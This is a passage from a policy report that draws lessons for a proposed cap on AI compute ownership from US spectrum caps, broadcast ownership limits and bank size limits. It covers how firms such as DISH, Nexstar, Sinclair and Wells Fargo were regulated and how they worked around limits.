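Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2018), in *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*, studied prices directly, using data from 33 OECD countries between 2002 and 2014. They followed each country over time as operators entered, merged and grew, so neither permanent differences between countries, such as terrain, nor trends shared by all the countries can explain their results.

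They found that concentration raised prices. Genakos and colleagues estimate that a merger turning four equal operators into three would raise customers' bills by 16.3% on average, with a 90% range of about 8% to 25%. Each remaining operator would invest 19.3% more, but total investment in the industry would not change significantly. (Woroch's review of earlier research reports the price result backwards, as a fall.)

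The two studies are compatible, because more spectrum can improve an operator's network while fewer rivals let it charge more. Woroch measures the concentration of spectrum holdings, while Genakos and colleagues measure the concentration of customers. The two were only weakly correlated in Woroch's data (0.13), so limiting the largest holdings of an input may do little to spread customers among more companies.

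The international study deserves more weight on how mergers affect prices, because it uses data from before and after markets changed. But it is evidence about concentration, not caps. Nobody has measured what American customers would have paid if the 45 MHz limit had stayed in place. US wireless service prices fell 3.6% in the year to March 2026 with three national operators, but they might have fallen faster with five.

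### DISH's small bidders

Rules that treat companies differently by size give large ones a reason to look small. The best-known American example is the auction of AWS-3 frequencies that ended in January 2015, in which the FCC offered 25% off to businesses with average annual revenue of no more than $15 million. Two little-known companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, won licences worth about $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in discounts. DISH, with revenue of around $14 billion a year, had an indirect 85% stake in each.

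The rules allowed a stake this large as long as the investor was not in control, so the FCC had to decide who was really running the two companies. It used a test from the 1960s based on who directs daily operations, sets policy, hires the staff, pays the bills, receives the profits and can use the facilities freely. In August 2015 the FCC concluded that DISH was in control and refused the discounts. The bidders then paid full price for some licences and gave up others.

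In 2017 a federal appeals court agreed that DISH controlled the two companies, but ruled that the FCC should have given them a chance to fix their contracts. The companies rewrote the contracts, but the FCC found in 2020 that DISH still had too much power, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. The FCC's test of who had actual control, rather than who owned the companies on paper, held up in court, but the dispute took seven years, starting in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. A compute cap that relied on the same kind of test, for instance to decide who controls rented chips, would need much faster decisions.

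### How chips differ from spectrum

Some of this experience applies directly to compute. A cap set at a fixed amount goes out of date as the total grows. The 45 MHz that was a quarter of the covered spectrum in 1994 would be 4% of today's total, too little for any national operator. Compute is growing far faster than spectrum did. A review clause is also dangerous if it lets healthy competition count as proof that the cap is unnecessary, since the cap may be one of the reasons for the competition. A temporary limit encourages companies to wait for it to expire, as AT&T's 3.45 GHz purchase shows.

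A cap on compute would be much harder to enforce than a cap on spectrum. Nobody may use mobile spectrum without a licence, and the FCC must approve every transfer, so it knows who holds each licence and can refuse a deal before it happens. A company that buys 100,000 GPUs generally needs no permission. A regulator would have to build a register of chips before it could cap their ownership.

A screen like the FCC's would also miss most growth in compute ownership. An operator can get more spectrum only from the government or another holder, and the FCC can review both kinds of transfer. Hyperscalers grow mainly by ordering new chips, without acquiring another company or its data centres. A compute screen would have to be based on the size of a company's holdings, whether or not there was a deal to review.

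The government decides how much spectrum is available for mobile use, so any spectrum one operator holds is unavailable to its rivals. This is the strongest argument for a spectrum cap, but it is weaker for compute because factories make more chips every year. If a cap stopped Google from ordering chips, other companies might buy them, or manufacturers might build fewer factories, leaving less compute overall. While chips are scarce, other companies are more likely to buy them, because they are already waiting for the same production slots. Once supply catches up with demand, a cap is more likely to reduce the total amount of compute than to redistribute it.

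A compute cap would be simpler than a spectrum cap in one way. The FCC had to measure holdings separately in hundreds of local markets, because spectrum in Dallas is useless to a customer in Detroit. A data centre in Texas can train a model for a company anywhere, so a regulator could use one national or world total. But the regulator would have to get that one total right, without the safeguard of local limits. Under the local spectrum cap, an operator could grow to cover the whole country and still face at least three other operators in every city.

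## What happened with media ownership caps

The FCC also limited how many radio and television stations one company could own, and its reasons were broader than in mobile telephony. Besides competition for audiences and advertisers, it wanted many independent owners deciding what counted as news, and stations that paid attention to their own towns. This makes broadcasting the closest precedent for a compute cap that aims to limit political power as well as high prices.

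### From three stations to 39% of homes

The national television limit began in 1941 as a cap on the number of stations one owner could have. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the order repealing the limit, traces how the limit loosened.

| Year | Most that one company could own | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
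| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations, reaching 25% of homes | FCC |
| 1996 | Stations reaching 35% of homes | Congress |
| 2003 | Stations reaching 45% of homes (never in force) | FCC |
| 2004 | Stations reaching 39% of homes | Congress |

A limit on the number of stations is easy to check, but it counts a station in New York the same as one in rural Montana. The FCC added a limit on audience reach in 1985 so that a company could not put all twelve of its permitted stations in the biggest cities. "Reach" meant the share of American television households in the company's markets, whether or not they watched its stations.

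The final cap of 39% was a political bargain. By 2004, the owners of CBS and Fox already exceeded 35%, and 39% was just high enough for both to keep all their stations.

The audience limit also included a discount for stations that broadcast on ultra high frequencies (UHF), because in 1985 their signals reached fewer homes than those of very high frequency (VHF) stations. If a company had only UHF stations in a market, the FCC counted only half the homes there. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of American homes while the FCC counted 39%.

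Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA shows how large the gap between official and actual reach can be. Nexstar, the country's biggest owner of local stations, agreed in August 2025 to buy its rival for $6.2 billion, and announced that the combined company would cover 80% of television households. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026) put its official reach at 54.5%. Because the discount counts homes in some markets at half, the 25.5-point difference is half the share of homes in those markets. The discount therefore applied to 51% of television households, and another 29% counted in full.

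The technical reason for the discount disappeared in 2009, when full-power stations switched to digital signals, which travel at least as well on UHF. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in April 2017 under a new chairman. Less than three weeks later Sinclair, another large station owner, announced a bid for Tribune Media. By 2026 the FCC was using the discount to argue against the cap. It wrote in its draft that repeal would not be "a radical departure", since companies could already reach 78% of homes. The factors that convert different chips into H100e could also go out of date, as the discount did.

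### Radio after 1996

Radio also had a national limit, 20 AM and 20 FM stations per company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended that limit and let one company own up to eight stations in each of the largest cities, up from four.

Radio ownership consolidated within a few years. The FCC's *Radio Industry Review 2002*, by George Williams and Scott Roberts, found that the number of owners fell by 34% between March 1996 and March 2002, although the number of commercial stations rose by 5%. The two largest companies had fewer than 65 stations each in 1996, and by 2002 Clear Channel had about 1,200.

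Clear Channel later took on large debts in a buyout, changed its name to iHeartMedia and went bankrupt in 2018, owing around $20 billion. It kept broadcasting and remained the country's largest radio owner. Bankruptcy does not necessarily break up the biggest company in a concentrated industry.

The FCC describes its experience reviewing radio deals case by case as "positive" and cites it as a reason to review television deals the same way. Listeners may or may not agree, depending on what they want from radio, and economists have studied only some of the things they want.

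### Running stations that another company owns

Broadcasters also found ways to run more stations than they could legally own. When a company has reached the limit in a city and wants another station, a friendly second company can buy the licence, often with a bank loan that the first company guarantees. Under a shared services agreement, the first company provides the building, equipment and engineers, and often the news programme. Under a joint sales agreement, it sells the station's advertising and keeps part of the money. It may also hold an option to buy the licence later at an agreed price. The second company, which the industry calls a sidecar, keeps the licence, a small staff and formal responsibility for what goes on air. A cloud contract can similarly let a developer use chips it doesn't own.

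Sinclair's sidecar is Cunningham Broadcasting, formerly Glencairn. Members of the family that controls Sinclair held most of Glencairn's non-voting stock. In 2001 the FCC found that Sinclair had improperly taken control of Glencairn and fined each company $40,000, but let the arrangement continue.

Sinclair tried something similar on a larger scale in its bid for Tribune. To satisfy the ownership limits, it proposed to sell stations in Dallas and Houston to Cunningham, and Chicago's WGN to a business associate of Sinclair's chairman for $60 million, a suspiciously low price. In 2018 the FCC questioned whether these were genuine sales and sent the matter to an administrative judge. Tribune abandoned the merger, and Sinclair paid $48 million in 2020 to settle this and other investigations. The FCC had much more power over Sinclair in 2018, when it could still refuse the deal, than in 2001,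 when the partnership was already running.

Nexstar's sidecar is Mission Broadcasting. Nexstar provides services to Mission's stations and, under accounting rules, includes Mission's results in its own financial statements. But the ownership rules treated Mission as a separate company.

When Nexstar bought Tribune in 2019, it had to sell WPIX in New York, the country's largest television market, to get under the national cap. Mission acquired WPIX at the end of 2020, and Nexstar ran it. In 2024 the FCC found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of the station and so broken the cap, and it proposed fines of about $1.8 million. State cable associations cited the case in December 2025 as a reason to reject the TEGNA merger. The case was still open in March 2026, when FCC staff called the objection moot because they were waiving the cap.

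The FCC made its main attempt at a general attribution rule in 2014. A company that sold more than 15% of the weekly advertising time on another station in the same market would be treated as owning that station. This mattered mainly for local limits, because the national figure counts each market only once. Congress soon allowed existing agreements to continue until 2025.

The courts and the FCC then repeatedly removed and restored the rule. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on procedural grounds in 2016, and the FCC readopted it that summer. A new FCC majority repealed it in 2017, in an order published as *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018). The Third Circuit overturned the repeal in 2019, so the commission had to reinstate the rule, as reported in Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules*. The Supreme Court reversed the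 Third Circuit's decision in 2021, eliminating the rule again.

A 15% threshold never stayed in force long enough for anyone to learn how well it works. It also left an obvious gap, since a company could still produce a rival's news under a shared services agreement. The FCC required stations to disclose those agreements but did not treat them as ownership.

### Where the cap and the merger stand

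The cap is still in force in early December 2026, but the FCC voted two to one on 6 August to repeal it. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027, according to the notice the FCC (2026) published in November. After that, the commission plans to judge large television deals one at a time.

Unions and nonprofits have asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the FCC's repeal of its TV ownership rule while it hears their case (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Pay-television and cable companies have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

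The dispute is about how Congress worded the 2004 law. Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the cap at 39%, instead of directly forbidding companies to exceed that figure. The FCC argues that it can therefore modify the rules again. The D.C. Circuit had read similar wording that way in 2002. To take away the commission's power, the court wrote, Congress "need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself."

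Gomez (2026) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that only Congress can change the cap because Congress set it. The American Television Alliance (2025), which lobbies for pay-television companies, had made the same argument before the vote. Opponents also point out that the 2004 law exempted the cap from the FCC's regular reviews and required companies that exceeded 39% to sell stations, which would be odd if the commission could change the cap whenever it liked. The FCC replies that an exemption from compulsory reviews does not prevent voluntary ones. A compute law could avoid this dispute by putting the limit in the statute and stating who, if anyone, may change or waive it.

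FCC staff had already approved Nexstar's merger with TEGNA on 19 March 2026. They waived the national cap and, in 23 markets, the limit of two stations per market. Nexstar promised to sell six stations, which would leave it with 259, and to increase local programming in the new markets for at least two years. Cable associations objected that Nexstar would recover eleven stations that the Justice Department had made it sell during the Tribune merger. The staff replied that the terms of the Justice Department settlement were outside their review.

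Antitrust law has proved a bigger obstacle to Nexstar than the cap. Thirteen states and the satellite company DirecTV are suing over the merger, and a federal court in California has issued a preliminary injunction. In August, the judge found that Nexstar had violated the injunction by making appointments to TEGNA's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). The Ninth Circuit heard an appeal over the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date* puts the trial in early July, almost two years after the companies signed their agreement.

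### Variety, advertising and costs

The best evidence on how consolidation affects audiences comes from radio, because so many stations changed hands at once. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel, 2001) compared 243 American radio markets in 1993 and 1997. The 1996 law loosened local limits more in large markets than in small ones, which helped separate the effect of mergers from other changes.

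Berry and Waldfogel found that consolidation reduced the number of new stations but increased the number of formats, such as country or news, relative to the number of stations. They found some evidence that the total number of formats rose too. A company with two rock stations in a city competes with itself, so it gains by changing the format of one. They also found that owners tended to choose similar but not identical formats, possibly to leave no gap for a newcomer.

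But two stations with different format labels may play many of the same songs. Andrew Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, compared playlists instead. When a company bought a competing music station, it made its two stations' playlists less alike, and their combined audience grew. However, the two stations also became more like their competitors, so overall variety did not increase. The extra listeners came from other stations in the same format. This weakens the claim that mergers gave the public more choice, but Sweeting did not find that they reduced it.

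*Effects of Mergers in Two-Sided Markets* (Przemysław Jeziorski, 2014) modelled the radio mergers of 1996 to 2006 and estimated that they made listeners 0.2% better off but cost advertisers $223 million a year. Radio companies had the most power over advertisers in small markets. In another paper that year, Jeziorski estimated that consolidation saved owners more than $1 billion a year. He did not have the companies' accounts, so he inferred the savings from which stations they chose to buy.

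If those estimates are right, the mergers saved far more than they cost advertisers. But some of the savings may have come from cutting the local service that the ownership limits were supposed to protect. For example, it is cheaper to have one presenter record programmes for ten cities than to employ ten presenters, but that presenter is much less likely than a local one to know about a flood in one of those cities.

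These papers provide little evidence about a national cap, because they study competition among stations in the same city and the 1996 law loosened local and national limits together. A listener in Boise has the same choice of stations whether or not the owners of those stations also own stations in Miami. In 2003 the FCC concluded that television's national cap was unnecessary for competition or diversity of viewpoints. It kept a cap to protect local stations from the national networks, because a station can more easily replace a network programme with a local one if the network does not own it.

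National size can still affect prices in television. Cable and satellite companies pay stations for permission to carry their channels, and an owner with more stations can threaten a larger blackout if they refuse its price. DirecTV and others told the FCC that Nexstar would use TEGNA's stations this way. These companies have an interest in the outcome because they would pay the higher fees, but the mechanism is plausible. Nexstar offered to extend its existing contracts at current rates for a limited time, which only postpones the problem.

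### Political content

*Local News and National Politics* (Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, 2019) tested the political effect of ownership more directly. It analysed transcripts from 743 television stations in 2017, the year Sinclair bought a small group of stations from Bonten Media. It compared changes in news coverage at the stations Sinclair bought with changes at other stations in the same markets, which rules out explanations such as a local election or a shift in the city's politics.

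After the purchase, the Sinclair stations increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter of the average level, mostly in place of local politics. Their language also moved to the right, measured by how closely it resembled phrases that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. The stations lost a small share of their viewers, so it is hard to argue that Sinclair was simply giving viewers what they wanted.

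This is strong evidence that an owner can change the political content of local news. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an owner's size, because it covers only one company, with known political preferences, over a few months. An owner with different politics might have shifted its stations' coverage to the left or not changed it.

The cap did not prevent any of this, because Sinclair was within the 39% limit at the time. A cap can limit how many homes one owner's choices reach, but it cannot make the owner fair. The UHF discount made that limit much weaker than the official 39%.

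Nexstar says that its stations broadcast over 28,000 more hours of local news a year, an increase of more than 12.5%, in the five years after it bought Tribune. The FCC's staff cited the figure when they approved the TEGNA merger. But Martin and McCrain's results show that hours are a poor measure, because a station can broadcast more "local news" while devoting less of it to the city council.

Supporters of repeal also appeal to democracy. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) opens by quoting A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, on the need for independent reporters in every town, city and county. The FCC argues that larger station groups can afford more reporting and can stand up to the national networks. Streaming strengthens its case, because broadcasters now control a smaller share of what Americans watch than they did when Congress set the cap at 39%.

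Case-by-case review also carries a political danger. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, reported one expert's warning that it would let FCC chairman Brendan Carr "shake down broadcasters". In September 2025, Carr had already criticised the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and urged stations to stop carrying his show. Within hours, Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval to buy TEGNA, announced that its ABC stations would drop the programme, and Sinclair did the same. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision.

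Six months later, the FCC's staff listed Nexstar's ability to replace network programmes among the benefits of the merger. That ability lets a station show a local debate in place of a network comedy, but it also lets a government that wants something off the air get results by pressing one company. The cap never removed this leverage, because the FCC must approve every transfer of a television licence, but it did give companies less to gain from pleasing the chairman, as long as nobody expected a waiver.

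## What happened with size limits on banks

American law limits how large a bank may grow by buying other banks, but not by attracting customers. In 2010 the Senate voted down a limit on size itself. The closest banking has come to a hard ownership cap was in 2018, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, punished Wells Fargo for mistreating its customers by ordering it to stop growing.

### The 10% limit on deposits

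The Riegle–Neal Act of 1994 allowed US banks to merge across state lines, but barred regulators from approving an interstate merger if the resulting bank would control more than 10% of all deposits at insured US institutions. The limit, set out in the US Code's *Interstate bank mergers* (2020), counts deposits at every affiliated bank, so a group cannot stay under it by keeping its banks legally separate.

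Riegle–Neal governs mergers, so a bank that passes 10% of deposits by opening branches or winning customers does not break the law or have to sell anything. Fortune (2023) reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all been above 10% since 2014, partly because of banks they bought during the 2008 financial crisis. Even the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2014) blurred the distinction between mergers and other growth when it described Riegle–Neal as a ban on holding more than 10% of deposits, which would have put all three banks in breach.

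Regulators may ignore the limit when a bank has failed or is about to fail, or when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, provides money for the rescue. JPMorgan benefited from this exception in 2023. Deposits at First Republic, a California bank, fell from $176.4 billion at the end of 2022 to $104.5 billion three months later, according to S&P Global. Regulators closed the bank on 1 May, and JPMorgan took over about $92 billion in deposits. JPMorgan already held 11.2% of the national total, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*, and the purchase added about half a percentage point.

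The FDIC lent JPMorgan $50 billion for five years and agreed to share losses on many of First Republic's loans. The agency expected the rescue to cost its insurance fund $13 billion, while JPMorgan expected an immediate after-tax gain of $2.6 billion, Banking Dive reported.

The country's largest bank won because regulators set the 10% limit aside and then compared bids on cost, without counting size against a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6955* explains that the FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its fund least. JPMorgan Chase (2023) stressed that it had won a competitive auction and protected every depositor. Americans for Financial Reform (2023), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, objected that the regulator had approved the deal without discussing JPMorgan's record, which included more than $1 billion in fines since 2020. Both accounts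 can be true, and the auction may have saved the insurance fund money while making concentration worse.

### The 10% limit on liabilities

Some of the firms that did the most damage in 2008, such as the investment bank Lehman Brothers, had few deposits and mainly borrowed from markets. Section 622 of the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that reformed American financial regulation, therefore measures size by liabilities, which are broader than deposits. A financial company may not buy or merge with another company if the combined company would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014).

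The Fed has to calculate and publish the total. In 2015 it was about $21.63 trillion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015), so the limit was about $2.16 trillion. For this limit, the law defines an American bank's "liabilities" as its assets, weighted by risk, minus its capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first), rather than as what the bank owes. US government bonds have a weight of zero, so a bank could buy any amount of them with borrowed money without moving closer to the limit.

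Like Riegle–Neal, section 622 permits internal growth and has an exception for failing banks. It adds little restriction on a bank that already has more than 10% of deposits and wants to buy another bank, but it matters more for purchases of securities firms and other companies that take no deposits. The Fed also barred companies at the limit from taking control of ordinary businesses through their merchant banking arms, which invest in such businesses for profit (Federal Reserve press release, November 2014).

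### The hard cap that Congress rejected

In 2010, Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman proposed an amendment to limit the size of banks whether or not they were making acquisitions. It would have capped each bank's share of the nation's insured deposits at 10% and its other liabilities at 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $300 billion at the time. For financial companies that did not own a bank, the limit on liabilities would have been 3% of GDP. The largest banks would have had to shrink, according to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*.

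Supporters of size limits thought a government would always rescue a bank whose collapse could bring down the economy, and that lenders, expecting this, would let the bank borrow cheaply and take too much risk. Americans for Financial Reform's *Summary of the SAFE Banking Act (a.k.a. Brown-Kaufman amendment)* (2010) cited an estimate that the assets of the six largest banks had grown from 17% to 63% of GDP in 15 years. It also argued against leaving the matter to the regulators who had failed before the crisis, since a limit set in the statute would not depend on their courage.

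Opponents of size limits did not think size was the main problem. Lawrence Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, argued that smaller banks would be less diversified and so more likely to fail, and that breaking up the largest would make it harder for banks to serve big American companies. The wider reform bill relied on more capital, closer supervision and a procedure for closing a very large bank that failed. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Dodd, voted against the amendment to limit bank size, which lost by 61 votes to 33, HuffPost (2010) reported.

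First Republic's collapse is evidence for both sides. The bank was far smaller than JPMorgan and served a narrow group of customers, so its failure fits Summers's warning. But its rescue made JPMorgan, already the largest bank, even larger, which is what Brown and Kaufman feared.

A limit of 10% of all banks' deposits does not stop every bank from doubling in size, because their shares stay the same. But a limit set as a percentage of GDP tightens when banking grows faster than the economy.

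### Seven years at $1.95 trillion

Wells Fargo's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Fed ordered the bank to improve its governance and risk management, and to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017 until it did. Banking Dive put that level at $1.95 trillion. The Fed measured the bank's assets as a daily average over two quarters, so shrinking for a few days would have achieved little.

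The freeze on Wells Fargo's assets held, and the bank had $1.93 trillion at the end of 2024. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion and Bank of America's from $2.3 trillion to $3.3 trillion.

Wells Fargo stayed under its asset cap by giving up some business. When companies rushed to deposit cash in 2020, it discouraged some large corporate deposits because they would have added to its assets. It stopped offering new personal lines of credit, sold its asset-management company and later stopped buying mortgages from other lenders. It expanded in credit cards, which earn a lot for each dollar lent, and in investment banking, where advising on mergers earns fees but adds almost nothing to assets. A cap on one quantity encourages a firm to earn more from each unit of it. An AI company with a fixed number of chips would have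 the same incentive, and safety research earns less per chip than serving paying customers.

The difference between Wells Fargo and its rivals overstates the effect of the freeze. The scandal also drove customers away, and some of the cuts were also meant to save money or reduce legal risk. Because only one bank was under the order, no comparison can fully separate these causes.

The freeze was slow to remedy bad management at Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after the bank met the order's conditions and an outside reviewer examined its work. The Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order in March 2026, which left Wells Fargo with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). In 2024 another federal regulator put a similar cap on the American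 retail banks of Canada's TD for failing to stop money laundering.

The freeze did not make banking less concentrated, and the Fed did not intend it to. JPMorgan, which was already larger than Wells Fargo, could take some of the business that Wells Fargo gave up. Freezing an AI company that is already over a cap is one option, but it could similarly help a bigger company.

### Moving assets off the balance sheet

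Every limit gives the firms it covers a reason to reduce the number that regulators measure while keeping the business behind it. Before 2008, capital was the number that mattered most to banks. International rules generally required a bank to have $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans, and bankers wanted to use less because it is expensive.

One solution was a conduit, a shell company that bought loans and other assets with money borrowed from investors for weeks or months at a time. The bank that created the conduit promised to repay any investors who refused to renew their loans to it. If the bank worded its promise as covering cash shortages rather than bad loans, American rules required about 80 cents of capital per $100 instead of $8. In practice the promise covered most losses too, because investors could usually demand their money before the assets officially defaulted.

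*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits that they guaranteed. Banks with less capital made more use of the guarantees that lowered their capital requirements, which suggests that avoiding those requirements was an important motive. When investors stopped renewing their loans to the conduits in 2007, most of the losses fell on the banks. Shares in banks with larger conduits also fell further at the start of the crisis.

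The banks had complied with the capital rules as written, which made the evasion hard to punish and easy to copy. An AI company could similarly avoid a cap that counted only owned chips by placing chips in a separate company, guaranteeing that company's debts and contracting to use every chip.

### Shrinking for the new year

The world's most important banks must hold extra capital, known as a surcharge. Regulators score each bank on its size, its links with other financial firms, its complexity and similar indicators, then sort the banks into buckets, with higher surcharges for higher buckets. This surcharge was the model for Jensen's 5% line. It did not stop JPMorgan's assets from growing by more than half between 2017 and 2024.

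Regulators measure many of the indicators on a single day, 31 December. A bank can lower its score for the whole year by closing some trades shortly before New Year and reopening them in January, a practice known as window dressing. Dropping one bucket reduces the bank's capital requirement by at least half a percentage point, according to the European research network SUERF. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is at least $5 billion less capital. Under the international method, scores also depend on what other banks do, so a bank that does nothing gets a higher score when its competitors shrink in December.

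Many banks do less business at the end of the year for reasons unrelated to the surcharge, so a fall in December is weak evidence that a bank is trying to lower it. Berry, Khan and Rezende compared the largest American banks with others that face no surcharge, and found that the scores of the largest fell more in the fourth quarter. They also examined indicators that help to decide whether a bank is on the list but do not affect its surcharge, and others that regulators average over a quarter or a year. A bank trying to lower its surcharge would gain little from cutting either kind at the last minute, and the results fitted that prediction.

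*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) also found larger year-end reductions at banks with more to gain. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, attributed about half of the year-end contraction at these banks to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, replied that US data from 2018 to 2023 do not make a "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case". That is a very high standard for a regulator to meet, and the reply does not explain why the indicators that affect the surcharge fall most. The evidence for window dressing is good, although the amount in any one year is less certain.

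The Federal Reserve (2026) proposed a simple remedy in March. It would replace several single-day measurements with averages, and would make the steps between surcharges smaller so that a bank gains less by falling below a threshold. The Fed had not adopted the proposal by 1 December, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, expected to finish soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

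Other parts of the proposal show how much lobbying a formula attracts. One component of the score currently divides a bank's short-term borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, which favours banks with a lot of loans. The Fed wants to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns about it. Each pair has taken the side that lowers its score relative to the other's.

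The banks also want the formula to adjust for economic growth. Its fixed coefficients date from around 2012, and the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) calculates that the economy has since grown by 91% in nominal terms. Under the formula, a bank that only kept pace with that growth would look almost twice as important to the financial system. The complaint is self-interested but fair. Six American banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the international ones, and the gap is the widest on record (Walker, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, 2026).

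### When one company controls another

Riegle–Neal counts deposits at affiliated banks, so regulators need to know which banks are affiliated. Under bank holding company law, one company controls another if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Fed finds that it has a "controlling influence" over management (summarized by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2020).

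The last test used to be very unclear. Investors with small stakes often promised the Fed in writing that they would stay passive, and lawyers had to infer the rules from scattered decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations*. In 2020 the Fed replaced much of this with published percentage thresholds. The more votes an investor has, the less business it may do with the company before the Fed presumes control (Covington, 2020; Simpson Thacher, 2020).

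| Investor's share of the votes | Business between the two that makes the Fed presume control |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | None by itself; the law presumes no control |
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more of the company's annual revenues or expenses |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more |
| 25% or more | Any amount, because the votes alone are enough |

The Fed also looks at board seats, shared managers and contracts that restrict the company's decisions. It presumes control when an investor has a third of the company's total equity, even if most of those shares carry no votes. Companies may present evidence to rebut these presumptions. White & Case (2020) notes that the Fed considers only how important business dealings are to the company that received the investment. A contract that is trivial to a large investor can therefore count if the smaller company depends on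 it.

This is a better starting point for an attribution rule than the FCC's test in the DISH case, because companies can check most of the percentages before they sign a deal. Under the same figures, a cloud company with 12% of an AI developer's votes would be presumed to control the developer once the developer spent 5% of its budget on that company's chips.

But the test starts from shareholdings, so a cloud company with no shares in a developer would normally fall outside it, even if the company supplied every chip the developer used. The test also determines who controls a company, whereas enforcing a compute cap may require knowing who can direct a particular group of chips.

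### Exceptions made in an emergency

In ordinary times, these limits have largely done what Congress and the Fed intended. The three largest banks cannot buy a healthy bank in another state, and Wells Fargo stayed at its ceiling for seven years. Regulators made exceptions in emergencies, and how they wrote those exceptions determined whether the effects lasted.

In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the Fed stopped counting loans that Wells Fargo made under two emergency programmes for businesses toward its size cap. It required the bank to give the profits from those loans to the Treasury or to nonprofits that support small businesses, and left the cap on everything else in place. As borrowers repaid, the exempt amount shrank. Under the exception for failing banks, however, the buyer keeps what it bought. JPMorgan did not have to sell First Republic's business when the panic ended, and the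 largest banks kept what they had acquired in 2008.

The U.S. House of Representatives has voted to narrow that exception. Its *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act* (2025) would let regulators waive a concentration limit only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary to prevent serious economic or financial harm, and only if no sound bank below the limit had made a qualified bid. Regulators would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days and publish the explanation. The FDIC could no longer use an offer from a bank over the limit as the benchmark for the cheapest rescue.

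The House passed the bill as a standalone measure in July 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026). A week later, it included similar terms in a larger package, which passed by 270 votes to 155 (ABA Banking Journal, *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act*, 2026). The package would also let the FDIC accept a more expensive bid if the buyer made up the difference to the insurance fund (House Financial Services Committee, *Section-by-Section*, 2026), which would give a smaller bank a way to win. The package needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026).

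A compute cap could have an even narrower exception. Regulators sold First Republic over a weekend because its depositors could withdraw their money on Monday morning. A bankrupt data-centre company has no depositors, and a court can keep its chips running for months while smaller buyers raise money. If no company under the cap could keep an essential service going in the meantime, the regulator could let one over the cap operate the chips for a fixed period but not buy them.

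## Choosing the unit, the total and the limit

A rule that no company may own more than 20% of compute doesn't specify the unit, the total that the percentage refers to, or what happens to the limit as that total grows. These choices can matter more than the percentage. Based on the figures for December 2025, zero, one or two developers would have exceeded a 10% cap on compute use, depending only on which estimate of the world total the law adopted.

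### Chips, operations, megawatts or dollars

The simplest unit is the number of chips, but a cap set that way goes out of date quickly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of US export rules, calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same processing power as about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or about 13,200 of the GPUs in its GB300 systems. Under a cap of 50,000 chips, a company could almost quadruple its compute by replacing its H100s with the same number of GB300 GPUs.

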